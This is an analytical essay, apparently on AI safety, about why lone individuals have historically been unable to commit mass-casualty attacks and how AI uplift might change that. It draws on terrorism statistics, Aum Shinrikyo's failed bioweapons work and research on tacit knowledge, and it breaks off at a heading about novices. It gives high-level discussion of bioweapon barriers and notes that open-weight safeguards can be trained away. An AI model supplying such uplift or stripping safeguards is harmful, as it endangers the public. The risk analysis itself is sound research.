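# Why individuals rarely commit catastrophic acts, and whether AI changes this

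## The question and a simple model of it

Catastrophic misuse here means the deliberate use of a tool or technology to kill or gravely harm thousands of people or more. Governments and armies have killed on that scale many times, and organised groups have occasionally done so, but as far as anyone knows, no individual acting alone ever has. Many people have hated a city, a nation or all of humanity enough to want its people dead, and for more than a century some of them have been able to get explosives and poisons. AI safety researchers study why none of them has killed on that scale because a lack of skill may be part of what stopped them, and AI systems can supply skill.

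The definition excludes accidents, however many people they kill. It also excludes harm that an AI system causes against the wishes of the people who built it and use it, which researchers call misalignment. The tool can be anything, such as a truck, a pathogen, a computer program, or an army under orders. The threshold of thousands of deaths is a convention. It is higher than the toll any lone attacker is thought to have caused, but low enough that a single severe attack on one city would reach it.

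A catastrophic act requires both motive, which is wanting to cause mass harm, and ability, which is having the skill, materials, time and help to do it. A restraint is anything that makes people less likely to want, attempt or complete such an act. Restraints can be deliberate, like police forces, or incidental, like the difficulty of growing a dangerous microbe.

### From Hobbes to Google DeepMind

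The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave an early political answer to the puzzle in *Leviathan* (1651). He held that people naturally love liberty and dominion over others, but accept the restraints of government in order to survive and live more contentedly. Without a visible power to keep them in awe and make them keep their agreements for fear of punishment, their natural passions lead to war. Hobbes worried about everybody, since even the weakest person can kill the strongest by plotting or by joining with others. His argument explains fairly well why ordinary people mostly leave each other alone, but it explains much less about the person who does not care about punishment. That gap was tolerable in 1651, because such a person, working alone with the weapons of the time, could kill only a limited number of people before somebody stopped him.

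Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, focused on that person in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay published in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. He pointed out that in the twentieth century, building a nuclear weapon required protected information and raw materials that were practically unobtainable, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to require large-scale activity. Joy expected genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics to require neither large facilities nor rare materials, so individuals and small groups would be able to abuse them. He called this prospect "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals".

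In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, quotes that passage and takes from it the division between motive and ability. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid accused Joy of tunnel vision for leaving out social factors, and in 2008 *Wired* itself reported that none of the three technologies had reached the level his scenario needed. The objection about social factors is more interesting, because a technology can put mass killing within a person's reach without anyone doing it, if other people notice, object, inform on him or refuse to help. Joy's essay is mainly about one barrier, the difficulty of carrying out the killing, and a forecast based on that barrier alone will be wrong if the others are strong.

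Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind brought Hobbes's answer and Joy's worry together in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025). They plan for artificial general intelligence, which they define as a system that matches at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. They cite Hobbes, among others, for the claim that humans have developed mature institutions against severe harm: social norms, domestic and international law, police forces, armies and intelligence services. They judge these institutions fairly effective against the worst deliberate harms, but grant that significant gaps remain.

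### Making harm impossible and making it undesirable

According to Shah and colleagues, institutions prevent severe harm both by making it impossible, as when police intercept an attacker before he strikes, and by making it undesirable, as when the threat of prison makes an attack unappealing to most people.

The first method includes incapacitation, which means physically stopping a person from acting, through arrest, imprisonment or death. The second is deterrence, which means making an act's expected consequences unattractive to the person considering it. Prison does both. Inmates cannot attack anyone outside, even if they want to, and the fear of imprisonment leads some people outside to drop their own plans.

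Deterrence and incapacitation are treated separately here because they fail in different cases. Deterrence takes few resources, since the threat of punishment lets one police force deter millions of people it will never meet, but it works only on people who mind the consequences and expect to face them. Incapacitation works on a fanatic as well as on a thief, provided that somebody finds him in time, and finding people takes many resources.

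The category "impossible" also covers more than incapacitation. Guarding enriched uranium makes building a nuclear bomb impossible for nearly everyone, without any arrests. Some of what makes mass killing impossible, such as the difficulty of microbiology, doesn't come from institutions at all. Severe deliberate harm is rare, but that alone doesn't show that institutions are fairly effective, because the difficulty of laboratory work may prevent much more of it than the police do.

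The words "most people" in the account of deterrence leave a remainder, and the remainder has a name. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which asks whether some future technology could devastate civilisation by default, coined the term apocalyptic residual for the actors who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. He argues that any large population will contain some people with a motive for mass destruction, given how much human characters and circumstances vary. He lists ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge for perceived injustices, extortion, delusion or mental illness, and plain curiosity about what would happen. (The extortionist sits a little awkwardly in that company. He wants the money and presumably plans to live to spend it, so a threat can still reach him.)

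Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population (1.2 billion of 8 billion people) or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. An act that kills five thousand people falls far below this threshold but is still catastrophic misuse as defined above. More people presumably have a motive for the smaller act than for the larger one, and some of them can be deterred, so the apocalyptic residual should be smaller than the group of people who want to kill thousands.

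### Four factors

Bostrom worries about the number of people who both want the destruction and have the power to cause it. One line of arithmetic converts that number into a rate.

*Expected catastrophic acts per year = population × share with the motive × share of those with the ability × share of those whom nothing deters or stops*

The formula starts with everyone alive and narrows to those who want to kill thousands, then to those among them who could, and then to those whom neither fear nor the police holds back. Each share refers to a given year, and the formula assumes that everyone who remains commits one act in that year.

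Nobody knows the true values. The numbers in the table are inventions, there only to show how the formula behaves.

| | Ability is scarce | Ability is common | Ability is common, enforcement is strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 8 billion | 8 billion | 8 billion |
| Share with the motive | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Share of those with the ability | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
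| Share of those who get through | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected acts per year | 0.008 | 8 | 0.008 |

In the first case, ability is scarce. If one in a million of the world's 8 billion people has the motive, that is 8,000 people. If one in 100,000 of them also has the ability, the expected number with both is 0.08, and if one in ten of those gets through, the expected rate is 0.008 catastrophic acts a year, or one every 125 years. If the ability share rises to one in 100 while motive and policing stay the same, 80 people have both and eight get through each year. The number of acts rises a thousandfold, just as the ability share did, because the formula multiplies its terms.

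The first and last columns both give one catastrophe every 125 years, but for different reasons, and the historical record alone would not show which world we were in. If a technology gave everyone the ability, the rate would rise to 800 a year in the world of scarce ability, but only to 0.08 a year, or one act every twelve or thirteen years, in the world of strict enforcement. The lower rate would still be bad, but it would be a different kind of problem. The effect of AI on the danger therefore depends on which restraint has kept catastrophes rare, and finding that out requires looking at each restraint separately.

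The record is weak evidence even about the overall rate. If acts occur at random at a rate of 0.008 a year, or one every 125 years on average, the chance of a century without one is about 45 per cent. At 0.03 a year, nearly four times that rate, the chance is about 5 per cent. A century without an act is therefore evidence against rates much above 0.03 a year, but it barely helps distinguish a rate of one act in 125 years from one in 10,000.

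### Why the shares depend on each other

The ability share in the formula is the share among people who have the motive. Using the share among people in general instead can cause a very large error. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one person in 1,000 worldwide, or 8 million people, has the skill and resources to kill thousands. If motive and ability were unrelated, 8 of the 8,000 people with the motive would also have the ability. With one in ten getting through, there would be 0.8 acts a year, or four every five years. The scarce-ability case instead assumes that one in 100,000 people with the motive has the ability. Both figures can be true if people who want to kill thousands are a hundred times less likely than the average person to be capable of it.

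A negative correlation between motive and ability can therefore reduce the danger by itself, by a factor of a hundred in this example. Amodei suspects that such a correlation exists, because people with the necessary training tend to have a lot to lose. If so, counting the world's trained virologists is a poor way to estimate the danger. This protection would also disappear as ability became universal, because everyone with the motive would then have the ability.

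The share who get through needs the same care. It depends on how well threats and police work against people who already want to kill thousands and are able to. The average citizen's respect for the law is a bad guide to this, partly because someone who has decided to die in the attack is hard to deter with threats.

The formula is also crude in that it counts an act that kills three thousand the same as one that kills three million. It treats people as independent, whereas Bostrom expects that one successful attack would give others the idea. It also holds three factors constant while the fourth changes, but in reality the other three would change too. After the second or third of those eight attacks, governments would be searching houses. Eight a year is best taken as a measure of how much the other restraints would have to compensate. To bring the rate back to 0.008 by enforcement alone,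 the share who get through would have to fall from one in ten to one in 10,000.

### Where AI and the restraints enter

Three terms describe how AI could change these numbers. Uplift is how much using AI increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with using the other tools available. A common comparison is with a search engine, and by that measure an AI system that only repeats what anyone could look up just as easily provides no uplift. Uplift affects the ability share.

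An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human direction. Amodei describes a future form that can be given a task lasting hours, days or weeks and will work on it as a capable employee would. An agent can therefore do the work of an accomplice as well as provide the information found in a textbook.

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters, the numbers it learned in training, are public, so anyone can run or alter it. Shah and colleagues note that a person who has the parameters can often remove the model's safeguards with some further training. The developer also cannot watch for dangerous users or cut off their access.

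The restraints that might explain why lone individuals rarely commit catastrophic acts affect different factors in the model. Scarce means keep the ability share low, because the materials are hard to get, the skills take years to learn, and most people who have them want something else. Coordination limits, meaning the difficulty and risk of recruiting, directing and trusting other people, also keep it low. They cap what one person can do through others, since every recruit to a secret plot might reveal it. The threat of punishment acts on the share who get through, and so does the power of a group over any one member. That power is older than police forces and works because several people of ordinary strength can together overpower one.

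Rulers need separate treatment because the factors in the formula have very different values for them. There are only a few hundred heads of state and government, so the population factor is tiny, but the office comes with an army, so the ability share is large. The main remaining restraint on a ruler who wants a massacre is that he needs soldiers, clerks and drivers to carry it out, and they can refuse.

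## How many people individuals, groups and states have killed

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, proposes that despite advances in technology, a person working alone today cannot kill more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He makes this argument in *Myth of the Lone Villain*, an essay he posted on his blog in 2012 and later revised with AI in mind. He asked weapons experts how many enemies one person could kill with weapons that one person can operate, and they answered several hundred. He then looked for a real person who had killed more than hundreds, and found nobody.

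Kelly gives two reasons. People are hard to kill, and killing many at once is complicated and requires helpers. Any helper might object, so the more destructive a project is, the harder it is to find people and money for it.

### The deadliest lone attacks

Kelly also writes that none of the rampage killers he found on a long list had killed more than 100 people. That is wrong, though the error does little to weaken his argument. An arsonist killed 192 people on the underground railway in Daegu, South Korea, in 2003. Another arsonist killed 87 at a New York nightclub in 1990, and a man driving a rented truck killed 86 in Nice in 2016. Anders Breivik killed eight people with a bomb in Oslo in 2011, then shot 69 dead at a Norwegian summer camp. A gunman in Las Vegas killed 60 in 2017.

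The pilot of an airliner can kill everyone on board. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot flew his aircraft into a French mountainside, killing the 149 other people on board. US investigators blamed the first officer of EgyptAir Flight 990 for a 1999 crash that killed 216 others, but Egypt disputes that finding. Two later crashes remain unresolved. All 132 people aboard a China Eastern jet died in 2022 after somebody moved the fuel switches for both engines to cutoff, according to US data described in AsiaOne's *US report China Eastern jet fuel supply was off* (2026). The data do not establish a cause, as AVweb's *NTSB Data Points To Fuel Cutoff In Deadly China Eastern 737 Crash* notes, and China has published no final report. The fuel switches of an Air India jet also moved to cutoff seconds after take-off in June 2025, and 260 people died. According to NDTV Profit's *Air India Crash Probe Nears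 End, Centre Tells Supreme Court* (2026), the investigation was in its last stage but had not yet established why the switches moved. Even if investigators blamed a pilot for the Air India crash, the highest toll for one person acting alone would still be in the hundreds.

So Kelly has the order of magnitude right. His comparison with the distant past is much weaker, because nobody has reliable counts of killings by lone individuals in Roman times, and several of the worst modern cases required a truck, an underground train or an airliner. Kelly replies that people could always burn a building or sink a ship. That is a fair point about what was possible, but he has no figures to go with it.

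These numbers show the most that anyone has done, which may be well below the most that someone could do. Gwern Branwen's online essay *Terrorism Is Not Effective* points out that most of the deadliest lone killers prepared little. Woo Bum-kon, a South Korean policeman who killed at least 56 people in 1982, started after a drunken argument with his girlfriend. Terrorist groups mostly choose harder methods and kill fewer people. Branwen's explanation is that their members prefer elaborate attacks that are fun to discuss with friends, and don't want to train for years and then never see each other again, even if that would kill more people. As a comparison from war, he cites Simo Häyhä, a Finnish sniper who killed more than 500 Soviet soldiers in the Winter War of 1939–40. Häyhä had an army behind him and months to do it, so he wasn't a lone attacker, but his example suggests that the civilian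 record is lower partly because civilian killers haven't made a sustained effort.

### Deaths per member of a team

Kelly suspects that a similar limit applies to groups, measured in deaths per person involved. The 19 hijackers of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people, or a little over 150 each, and fewer per person if the count includes the al-Qaeda members who planned and supported the attacks. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people, and Kelly puts the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki between 100,000 and 400,000, or about one to three per employee.

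It is hard to decide who counts as part of a team, as Kelly partly admits. Two bombers carrying about 25 men dropped the two bombs. If only the crews count, they killed an average of at least 4,000 people each. The ratio for the whole project is also low because it divides the deaths from the first two bombs by everyone who worked on inventing them. A third bomb would have killed many more people without requiring another 130,000 employees. Because this average is low when a weapon is new and rises as its owner keeps using it, it can't support a general law about how many people each participant can kill.

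However, nobody has yet obtained a nuclear weapon without a very large organisation. This is evidence about how many people an attacker needs in total, but it doesn't establish how many people each of them kills.

### Groups and states

The next table sets the three levels side by side. The figures for states are commonly cited estimates, and several of them are contested.

| Who killed | Event | Deaths |
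|---|---|---|
| One person | Las Vegas shooting, 2017 | 60 |
| One person | Oslo and Utøya attacks, 2011 | 77 |
| One person | Truck attack in Nice, 2016 | 86 |
| One person | Germanwings crash, 2015 | 149, excluding the co-pilot |
| One person | Daegu underground fire, 2003 | 192 |
| Non-state group | Hamas-led attack on Israel, 7 October 2023 | About 1,200 |
| Non-state group | 11 September attacks, 2001 | Nearly 3,000 |
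| Non-state group | Islamic State, all attacks and military operations | More than 33,000 |
| State | Rwandan genocide, 1994 | 500,000 to 800,000, with some higher estimates |
| State | Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, 1975–79 | 1.5 to 2 million |
| State | The Holocaust, 1941–45 | About 6 million Jews |
| State | Famine of China's Great Leap Forward, 1959–61 | 15 to 55 million |
| Several states | Second World War, 1939–45 | 60 to 85 million |

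The figures for Hamas and Islamic State come from *Hamas’s October 7 Attack* by CSIS, a Washington think tank, which ranks 7 October as the third-deadliest terrorist attack since 1970. The 7 October Parliamentary Commission's *Executive Summary* gives a more exact toll of 1,182. More than 1,000 Hamas fighters crossed into Israel that day, so each killed about one person on average, far fewer than the Germanwings co-pilot killed alone.

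CSIS leaves out attacks on military targets, fighting over territory, insurgent tactics in active conflicts and campaigns of ethnic cleansing. Those exclusions make sense in a ranking of terrorist attacks, but they remove some of the worst atrocities armed groups have committed, including Islamic State's massacres of Yazidis in 2014. A ranking of all killings by non-state groups would have higher death tolls near the top.

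The entries for states differ in how deliberate the killing was. The organisers of the Holocaust and the Rwandan genocide intended the deaths. In the Great Leap famine, the Chinese government seized grain based on inflated harvest reports, and historians disagree about how much its leaders knew and when. Much of that death toll may therefore fall outside catastrophic misuse, which requires deliberate harm. Estimates of the famine's death toll vary widely because researchers have to use incomplete population records to estimate how many people would have died anyway. The Second World War total includes soldiers, murdered civilians and people who died of hunger and disease.

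These uncertainties don't affect the comparison between individuals, groups and states. The Holocaust alone killed about 2,000 times as many people as the attacks of 11 September. If the famine killed 30 million people in three years, it killed around 27,000 a day, nine times the toll of 11 September. States carried out all of the largest deliberate killings, so deliberate mass killing is rare only for individuals and small groups.

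The rulers who ordered such killings were also individuals, but as Kelly points out, Hitler and Mao needed many helpers. This doesn't explain why so many people helped them, which is a question about how rulers secure obedience. It does mean that the boundary between one person's act and a state's act depends on whether the killing requires helpers. If a machine could do their work, the same killing would count as one person's act and move from the bottom of the table to the top.

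### How the size of terrorist attacks varies

A list of the worst cases doesn't reveal whether they are freaks or the extreme end of a regular pattern. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, looked for such a pattern in a database of more than 28,000 terrorist attacks since 1968. In 9,101 of them somebody died. The average deadly attack killed four people, and the largest killed 2,749, which is the toll in New York on 11 September. (The database counts that day's attacks as three events, one for each place.)

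They found that attacks killing at least 12 people closely follow a power law. In a power law, the probability of an event of size *x* is proportional to *x*^−α, where α, the exponent, controls how quickly large events become rare. For deaths they estimated α at 2.38. To find how often an attack reaches a given size *or more*, one subtracts 1 from the exponent:

*Number of attacks killing at least x people ∝ x^−(α − 1)*

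With an exponent of 2.4, each tenfold increase in the minimum death toll makes attacks about 25 (10^1.4) times rarer. If 1,000 attacks kill at least ten people each, the model predicts about 40 that kill at least 100, between one and two that kill at least 1,000, and 0.06 that kill at least 10,000, or a 6 per cent chance of one such attack.

That is a much slower decline than people are used to. Human heights follow a bell curve, and nobody is ten times the average height. Clauset and his co-authors calculated that if heights in the United States followed a power law with the same average, one American would be as tall as the Empire State Building. They also adapted an existing statistical model of terrorism, based on countries' politics and economies, to predict deaths. The highest toll it predicted for any attack was under ten.

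Large attacks also account for more of the deaths than their rarity suggests. An attack ten times larger is 25 times rarer but kills ten times as many people, so attacks in each tenfold size range cause about 40 per cent as many deaths in total as those in the range below. The formula sets no maximum death toll, so any limit has to come from outside it, at the very least from the number of people alive.

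Deaths in war are even more concentrated in the largest events. Nassim Nicholas Taleb and Pasquale Cirillo, in a chapter of *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), analysed deaths in violent conflicts and found that extreme death tolls are likely enough that, in one version of the data, the average is mathematically undefined. On estimates like theirs, the conflicts in each tenfold size range together kill two to four times as many people as those in the range below, so a few enormous wars account for most of the deaths. They estimate that the true average death toll of a conflict is probably at least three times the average in the historical record, because the record is too short to include enough of the largest wars.

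### Was 11 September an outlier?

*Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2012) tested whether the 11 September attack on New York was an outlier, using data on 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. It was nearly six times as deadly as the next-largest event in the data, the 2007 truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, which killed about 500 people.

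They removed the New York attack from the data so that it couldn't influence the estimate. They then drew attacks at random from the rest, putting each one back before drawing the next, until they had a new data set of the original size. They fitted a power law to the attacks in this set that killed ten or more people, and used it to calculate the chance that at least one attack would kill 2,749 or more. They repeated this 10,000 times to see how much the estimate depended on which attacks were in the sample.

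Each deadly attack had, on average, about a 1 in 37,000 chance of being that large. Over 13,274 attacks, that gives an expected 0.36 events, and so roughly a 30 per cent chance of at least one in the forty years, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 20 to 41 per cent. Using an algorithm to set where the tail begins raised the estimate to 35 per cent and widened the interval to 18 to 67 per cent.

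The estimate also depends on which curve is fitted to the data. It was 19 per cent with a stretched exponential, which falls faster than a power law at extreme sizes, and 11 per cent with a log-normal, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve. The 2007 study had rejected the log-normal, but Clauset and Woodard could not rule out either alternative, so they report a range of 11 to 35 per cent. Even at 11 per cent, an attack of that size was unsurprising given the smaller ones.

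The curves disagree more beyond the range of the data. Under the power law, about 1 in 930,000 deadly attacks would be ten times as deadly as the one on New York. At 2,000 deadly attacks a year, roughly the level of 2007, that is one about every 460 years. Under a log-normal, the wait would be much longer, and the data include no attacks of that size to show which curve is right.

Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of another attack as large as the one on New York between 2012 and 2021. They put it at 19 to 46 per cent if deadly attacks continued at the 2007 rate, 4 to 12 per cent if there were 400 a year, and 64 to 94 per cent if there were 10,000 a year. No such attack happened. That is roughly what one would expect in the first two cases and would be somewhat surprising in the third, so the outcome is little evidence of whether the method works.

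Later studies have done more to extend this pattern than to test it. *Spatio-temporal extreme event modeling of terror insurgencies* (2021) reports heavy-tailed casualties in Iraq, Pakistan, Afghanistan, India and Colombia, the countries with the deadliest attacks. *Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria* (2026) gives power-law exponents for deaths per event in those two wars, but it assumes a power law on theoretical grounds and does not examine how well one fits the data. The death toll of the 7 October 2023 attack falls in the wide gap between those of Sinjar and New York, where an occasional event would be expected if the distribution is heavy-tailed.

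### Why the pattern may not apply to individuals

Clauset and Woodard's method doesn't account for who carried out an attack, and organisations carried out the largest attacks in their data. The evidence therefore doesn't show that a lone attacker is bound to kill thousands eventually. Whether the curve applies to individuals depends on what produces it, which nobody knows.

*A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) describes two possible explanations. The first, which Clauset, Young and Gleditsch proposed, is a contest between planners and the state in which more ambitious attacks are exponentially less likely to get beyond the planning stage. As an invented example, suppose each extra month of preparation doubles the number of people an attack would kill, but only 38 per cent of plots survive each extra month. If plotters are as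 likely to aim for a long preparation as for a short one, attacks ten times larger will be 25 times rarer, which matches the observed exponent.

In the second explanation, terrorists gather in cells that merge and break up. Over time this produces a few large cells and many small ones, and the model assumes death tolls have the same distribution.

The two explanations imply different limits on large attacks. In the first, large plots are common but something stops most of them, so a tool that shortened preparation would make large attacks more frequent. In the second, severity depends on the size of the group, and one person is the smallest possible group. A lone attacker would therefore be among the least deadly unless something gave him the capacity of a large group. Both explanations were designed to reproduce the death tolls, so the tolls can't be used to choose between them.

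### What the record leaves out

The record covers only a few decades, and its quality varies. The database contains few domestic attacks from before 1998. After that date, the estimated exponent rises from about 2 to about 2.5. Clauset and his co-authors suspect that this is partly because of the missing smaller attacks. Governments may also have understated the severity of attacks before 2000. The other main collection, the Global Terrorism Database, lists more than 200,000 incidents from 1970 to 2018 but excludes attacks by states. *Geometric persistence and distributional trends in worldwide terrorism* (2023) explains that the database's definition of terrorism covers only non-state actors.

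Foiled plots are a more serious omission. Clauset and Woodard's data contain only attacks that took place, so their probabilities, including the estimate of 30 per cent in forty years, already reflect the arrests, failed bombs and abandoned plans of the period. They don't show how many attacks there would have been without the policing of the time.

The method also assumes that attacks are independent and identically distributed, meaning that one attack's size doesn't affect another's and the process producing them stays the same. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, reports that other statisticians questioned this assumption, and Clauset and Woodard themselves say it would be foolish to believe it in a very strong sense. In its favour, data from before 1998 alone give a similar estimate, and the pattern persisted through the end of the Cold War and the spread of suicide attacks.

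That stability is reassuring about the technologies people were using. In the 2007 study, explosives and firearms accounted for 87 per cent of the attacks that killed or injured anyone, while chemical and biological weapons accounted for 19 of the 10,878 attacks. The exponent for those 19 is only 1.5, which means that an attack ten times larger would be just three times rarer. But that calculation counts injuries as well as deaths, and the figure for the largest case, the sarin attack on the Tokyo underground, is too high. Nineteen attacks are also far too few to show what would happen if such weapons became common.

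No amount of research could fill the last gap. If somebody had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it. Philosophers call this kind of distortion an observation selection effect. If 1,000 civilisations each faced a 50 per cent chance of such an act within a century, and another 1,000 each faced a 1 per cent chance, about 500 of the first group and 990 of the second would still have historians afterwards. The historians in both groups would find the same record, in which no such act had ever occurred.

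Philosophers disagree about whether the historians can learn anything from being alive. Some would say that a historian should think he is twice as likely to be in the safer group as in the other, other things being equal, because it has about twice as many survivors. Others reply that he could never have observed his own civilisation's extinction, so he can't infer anything from its absence. The dispute matters only for acts that leave few or no observers. An individual who killed five thousand people, or even five million, would have left plenty of witnesses, so the absence of any such case is ordinary evidence about how rare such acts are.

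## Why those who want mass harm usually lack the means

Few people have both the desire and the ability to kill thousands, and Amodei bases his argument about AI and mass killing on this. He writes that a person able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a stable and disciplined personality, and a lot to lose. Only malice, an intense grievance or instability would lead someone like that to kill huge numbers of people for no benefit. A disturbed loner can shoot people at a school but probably can't make a pathogen. Amodei therefore suspects a negative correlation between motive and ability, which AI could break by giving the loner a virologist's abilities without the training.

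Training could explain in two ways why people able to cause mass harm rarely want to. Years of study filter out people who are impatient or erratic, and qualified scientists then have a salary, a reputation and colleagues they would lose by committing a crime. AI would weaken the second protection more than the first if a chatbot still took months to guide someone through a project, because the work would filter out impatient people without giving the rest a career to lose.

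Amodei offers the correlation as a plausible guess and cites no measurements of it. Research on violent extremists only partly supports it.

### Engineers, a mathematician and a biodefence scientist

For *Engineers of Jihad* (2016), the social scientists Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog collected biographies of several hundred members of violent Islamist groups. About 45 per cent of those whose university subject was known had studied engineering, several times the share among students in the same countries. Gambetta and Hertog concluded that recruitment for technical skills explained little of this difference. They put more weight on blocked ambition, since many graduates in the Muslim world could not find the jobs they had trained for, and on a liking for order and clear-cut answers among some of the people who choose engineering.

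A long and demanding education did not keep these people out of violent groups. But the finding about blocked ambition supports half of Amodei's explanation. A degree gives someone a lot to lose only if it leads to a good job, and Saudi Arabia, where engineers could find good jobs, was an exception to the pattern.

Amodei answers the point about educated terrorists in a footnote. If an attack is hard, the people who succeed at it will mostly be skilled, even if skilled people seldom want to attack anyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people want to carry out a difficult attack and 100 of them are skilled. If one in ten of the skilled people succeeds, and one in 10,000 of the others, there will be about ten skilled attackers and one unskilled one. Someone who studied those eleven would conclude that skilled people are the dangerous ones, although only 1 per cent of the people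 who wanted to attack were skilled.

Skilled people may be overrepresented among successful attackers because unskilled attackers tend to fail. This explains less well why Gambetta and Hertog found so many engineers in extremist groups, since they counted members whether or not those members had carried out anything difficult. But an engineering degree doesn't teach microbiology. Nobody has measured the correlation that matters, between wanting to kill thousands of people and having the particular skills to do it.

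Some individuals have had both motive and unusual ability. Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician with an anti-technological ideology, posted and planted bombs that killed three people, and evaded the FBI for nearly twenty years. Bruce Ivins worked on anthrax at a US Army biodefence laboratory. The FBI concluded that he sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, but he killed himself before any trial, and some scientists still doubt the case. Amodei thinks such people become famous because they are so unusual. He also notes that capable offenders are hard to catch, so the known cases may undercount them.

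Ivins is the harder case for the theory. He had the training and stable career that, according to the theory, should have made him unlikely to attack anyone, yet the letters killed five people. Some of the letters told the recipient to take antibiotics, which suggests the sender was not trying to kill as many people as possible. The FBI thought he wanted to revive interest in a vaccine he had worked on. If so, he had the ability and a motive to kill, but no motive to kill on a large scale.

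### Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientists

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo did want mass murder. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, traces how its leader, Shoko Asahara, went from predicting the apocalypse to trying to start it. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan, about two dozen properties there, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. It spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons and even bought a military helicopter. Seiichi Endo, who ran its biological programme, had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. (Amodei's essay calls Endo the leader of the cult, but he wasn't.)

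Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme appears to have harmed no one, despite repeated attempts over several years. Its chemical programme killed 20 people and made thousands ill in two sarin attacks, in Matsumoto in 1994 and Tokyo in 1995, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). The cult had hoped to bring about the end of the world, so this was a very small fraction of the harm it wanted. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) concluded that killing on a large scale with biological weapons may be far harder than many people had claimed.

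Much of what outsiders know about the reasons comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a study led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, that drew on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult. Endo had trained in a different branch of microbiology from the one he needed and had little practical experience of it. About a dozen members of the inner circle did the sensitive work themselves, including driving the trucks, and several of them exaggerated the progress of their pet projects to please Asahara. The Japanese police were "remarkably lax", but even their occasional action badly disrupted the cult's work. When officers arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase in 1990, the cult thought a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities, though the police didn't know about them.

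Asahara himself concluded from the failures that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

Bleek thinks Aum's blundering mattered about as much as the difficulty of the task. He also thinks the cult faced several obstacles, any one of which would probably have stopped it. A more competent group might therefore do better, but Aum would not have succeeded by fixing one mistake. An AI adviser could have corrected some of Endo's technical errors. It would not have calmed the leaders' fear of the police, and Asahara could have learned the truth from it only if he had asked it instead of his own people.

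Aum Shinrikyo shows that the ability to cause mass harm is scarce, which is why researchers usually cite it. It is weaker evidence that capable people are less likely to want mass harm, because Seiichi Endo joined despite having a scientific career ahead of him.

### Skill that people learn only by practice

Among other things, Endo lacked tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn only by practice. Reading a recipe, for example, doesn't teach a baker to tell by touch when dough is ready.

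Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, studied past weapons programmes, including those of the United States, the Soviet Union, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo. She found that having the right information and experts did not guarantee success, because the outcome also depended on management, the organisation of the work and the social setting. Secrecy made success harder because a covert programme has to restrict who talks to whom, and people pass on practical skill mostly by working together.

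*Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) reviews the book in which Ouagrham-Gormley developed the argument. A written protocol contains only what its author could put into words. A researcher who can demonstrate it usually accompanies it to a new laboratory, where the staff adapt it and rarely record how. Political pressure also distorts the work. Soviet staff sometimes faked results to satisfy rigid plans. Frightened scientists in Iraq and Libya gave their dictators unrealistic reports about nuclear weapons, much as Aum's inner circle misled Asahara.

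The Soviet programme still produced biological weapons in enormous quantities, so a state with enough people and time can get past these barriers. An individual has neither, and whether he can get past the barriers with AI depends on what kind of tacit knowledge he lacks. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) uses three categories from the sociologist Harry Collins. Weak tacit knowledge is whatever people could write down but haven't, somatic knowledge is in the hands and senses, and communal knowledge comes from living among practitioners. A language model trained on enough text could plausibly supply much of the weak kind. It can also use a photograph to comment on what went wrong, but it can't practise for the user.

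The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) agrees that AI systems can provide some kinds of tacit knowledge. OpenAI tried to measure how much by writing multiple-choice questions with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. In principle, only people with hands-on experience or contacts in the field would know the answers. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), every model tested beat 63 per cent, the 80th-percentile score among scientists with doctorates, but none beat the 80 per cent that experts reached by consensus. These scores are impressive, but the test is a slightly strange measure of tacit knowledge, because if somebody can write the question down and mark the answer, at least part of the knowledge is not tacit.

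In an interview summarised by George Mason University (2024), Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that AI removes the barrier, because new tools require new expertise. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes a more recent analysis arguing that sceptics overstate the barrier and that current models can accurately guide a user through a demanding piece of virology. Beginners may still not be able to follow accurate guidance, and this can only be tested by having them try it in a laboratory.

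### What happens when novices get AI

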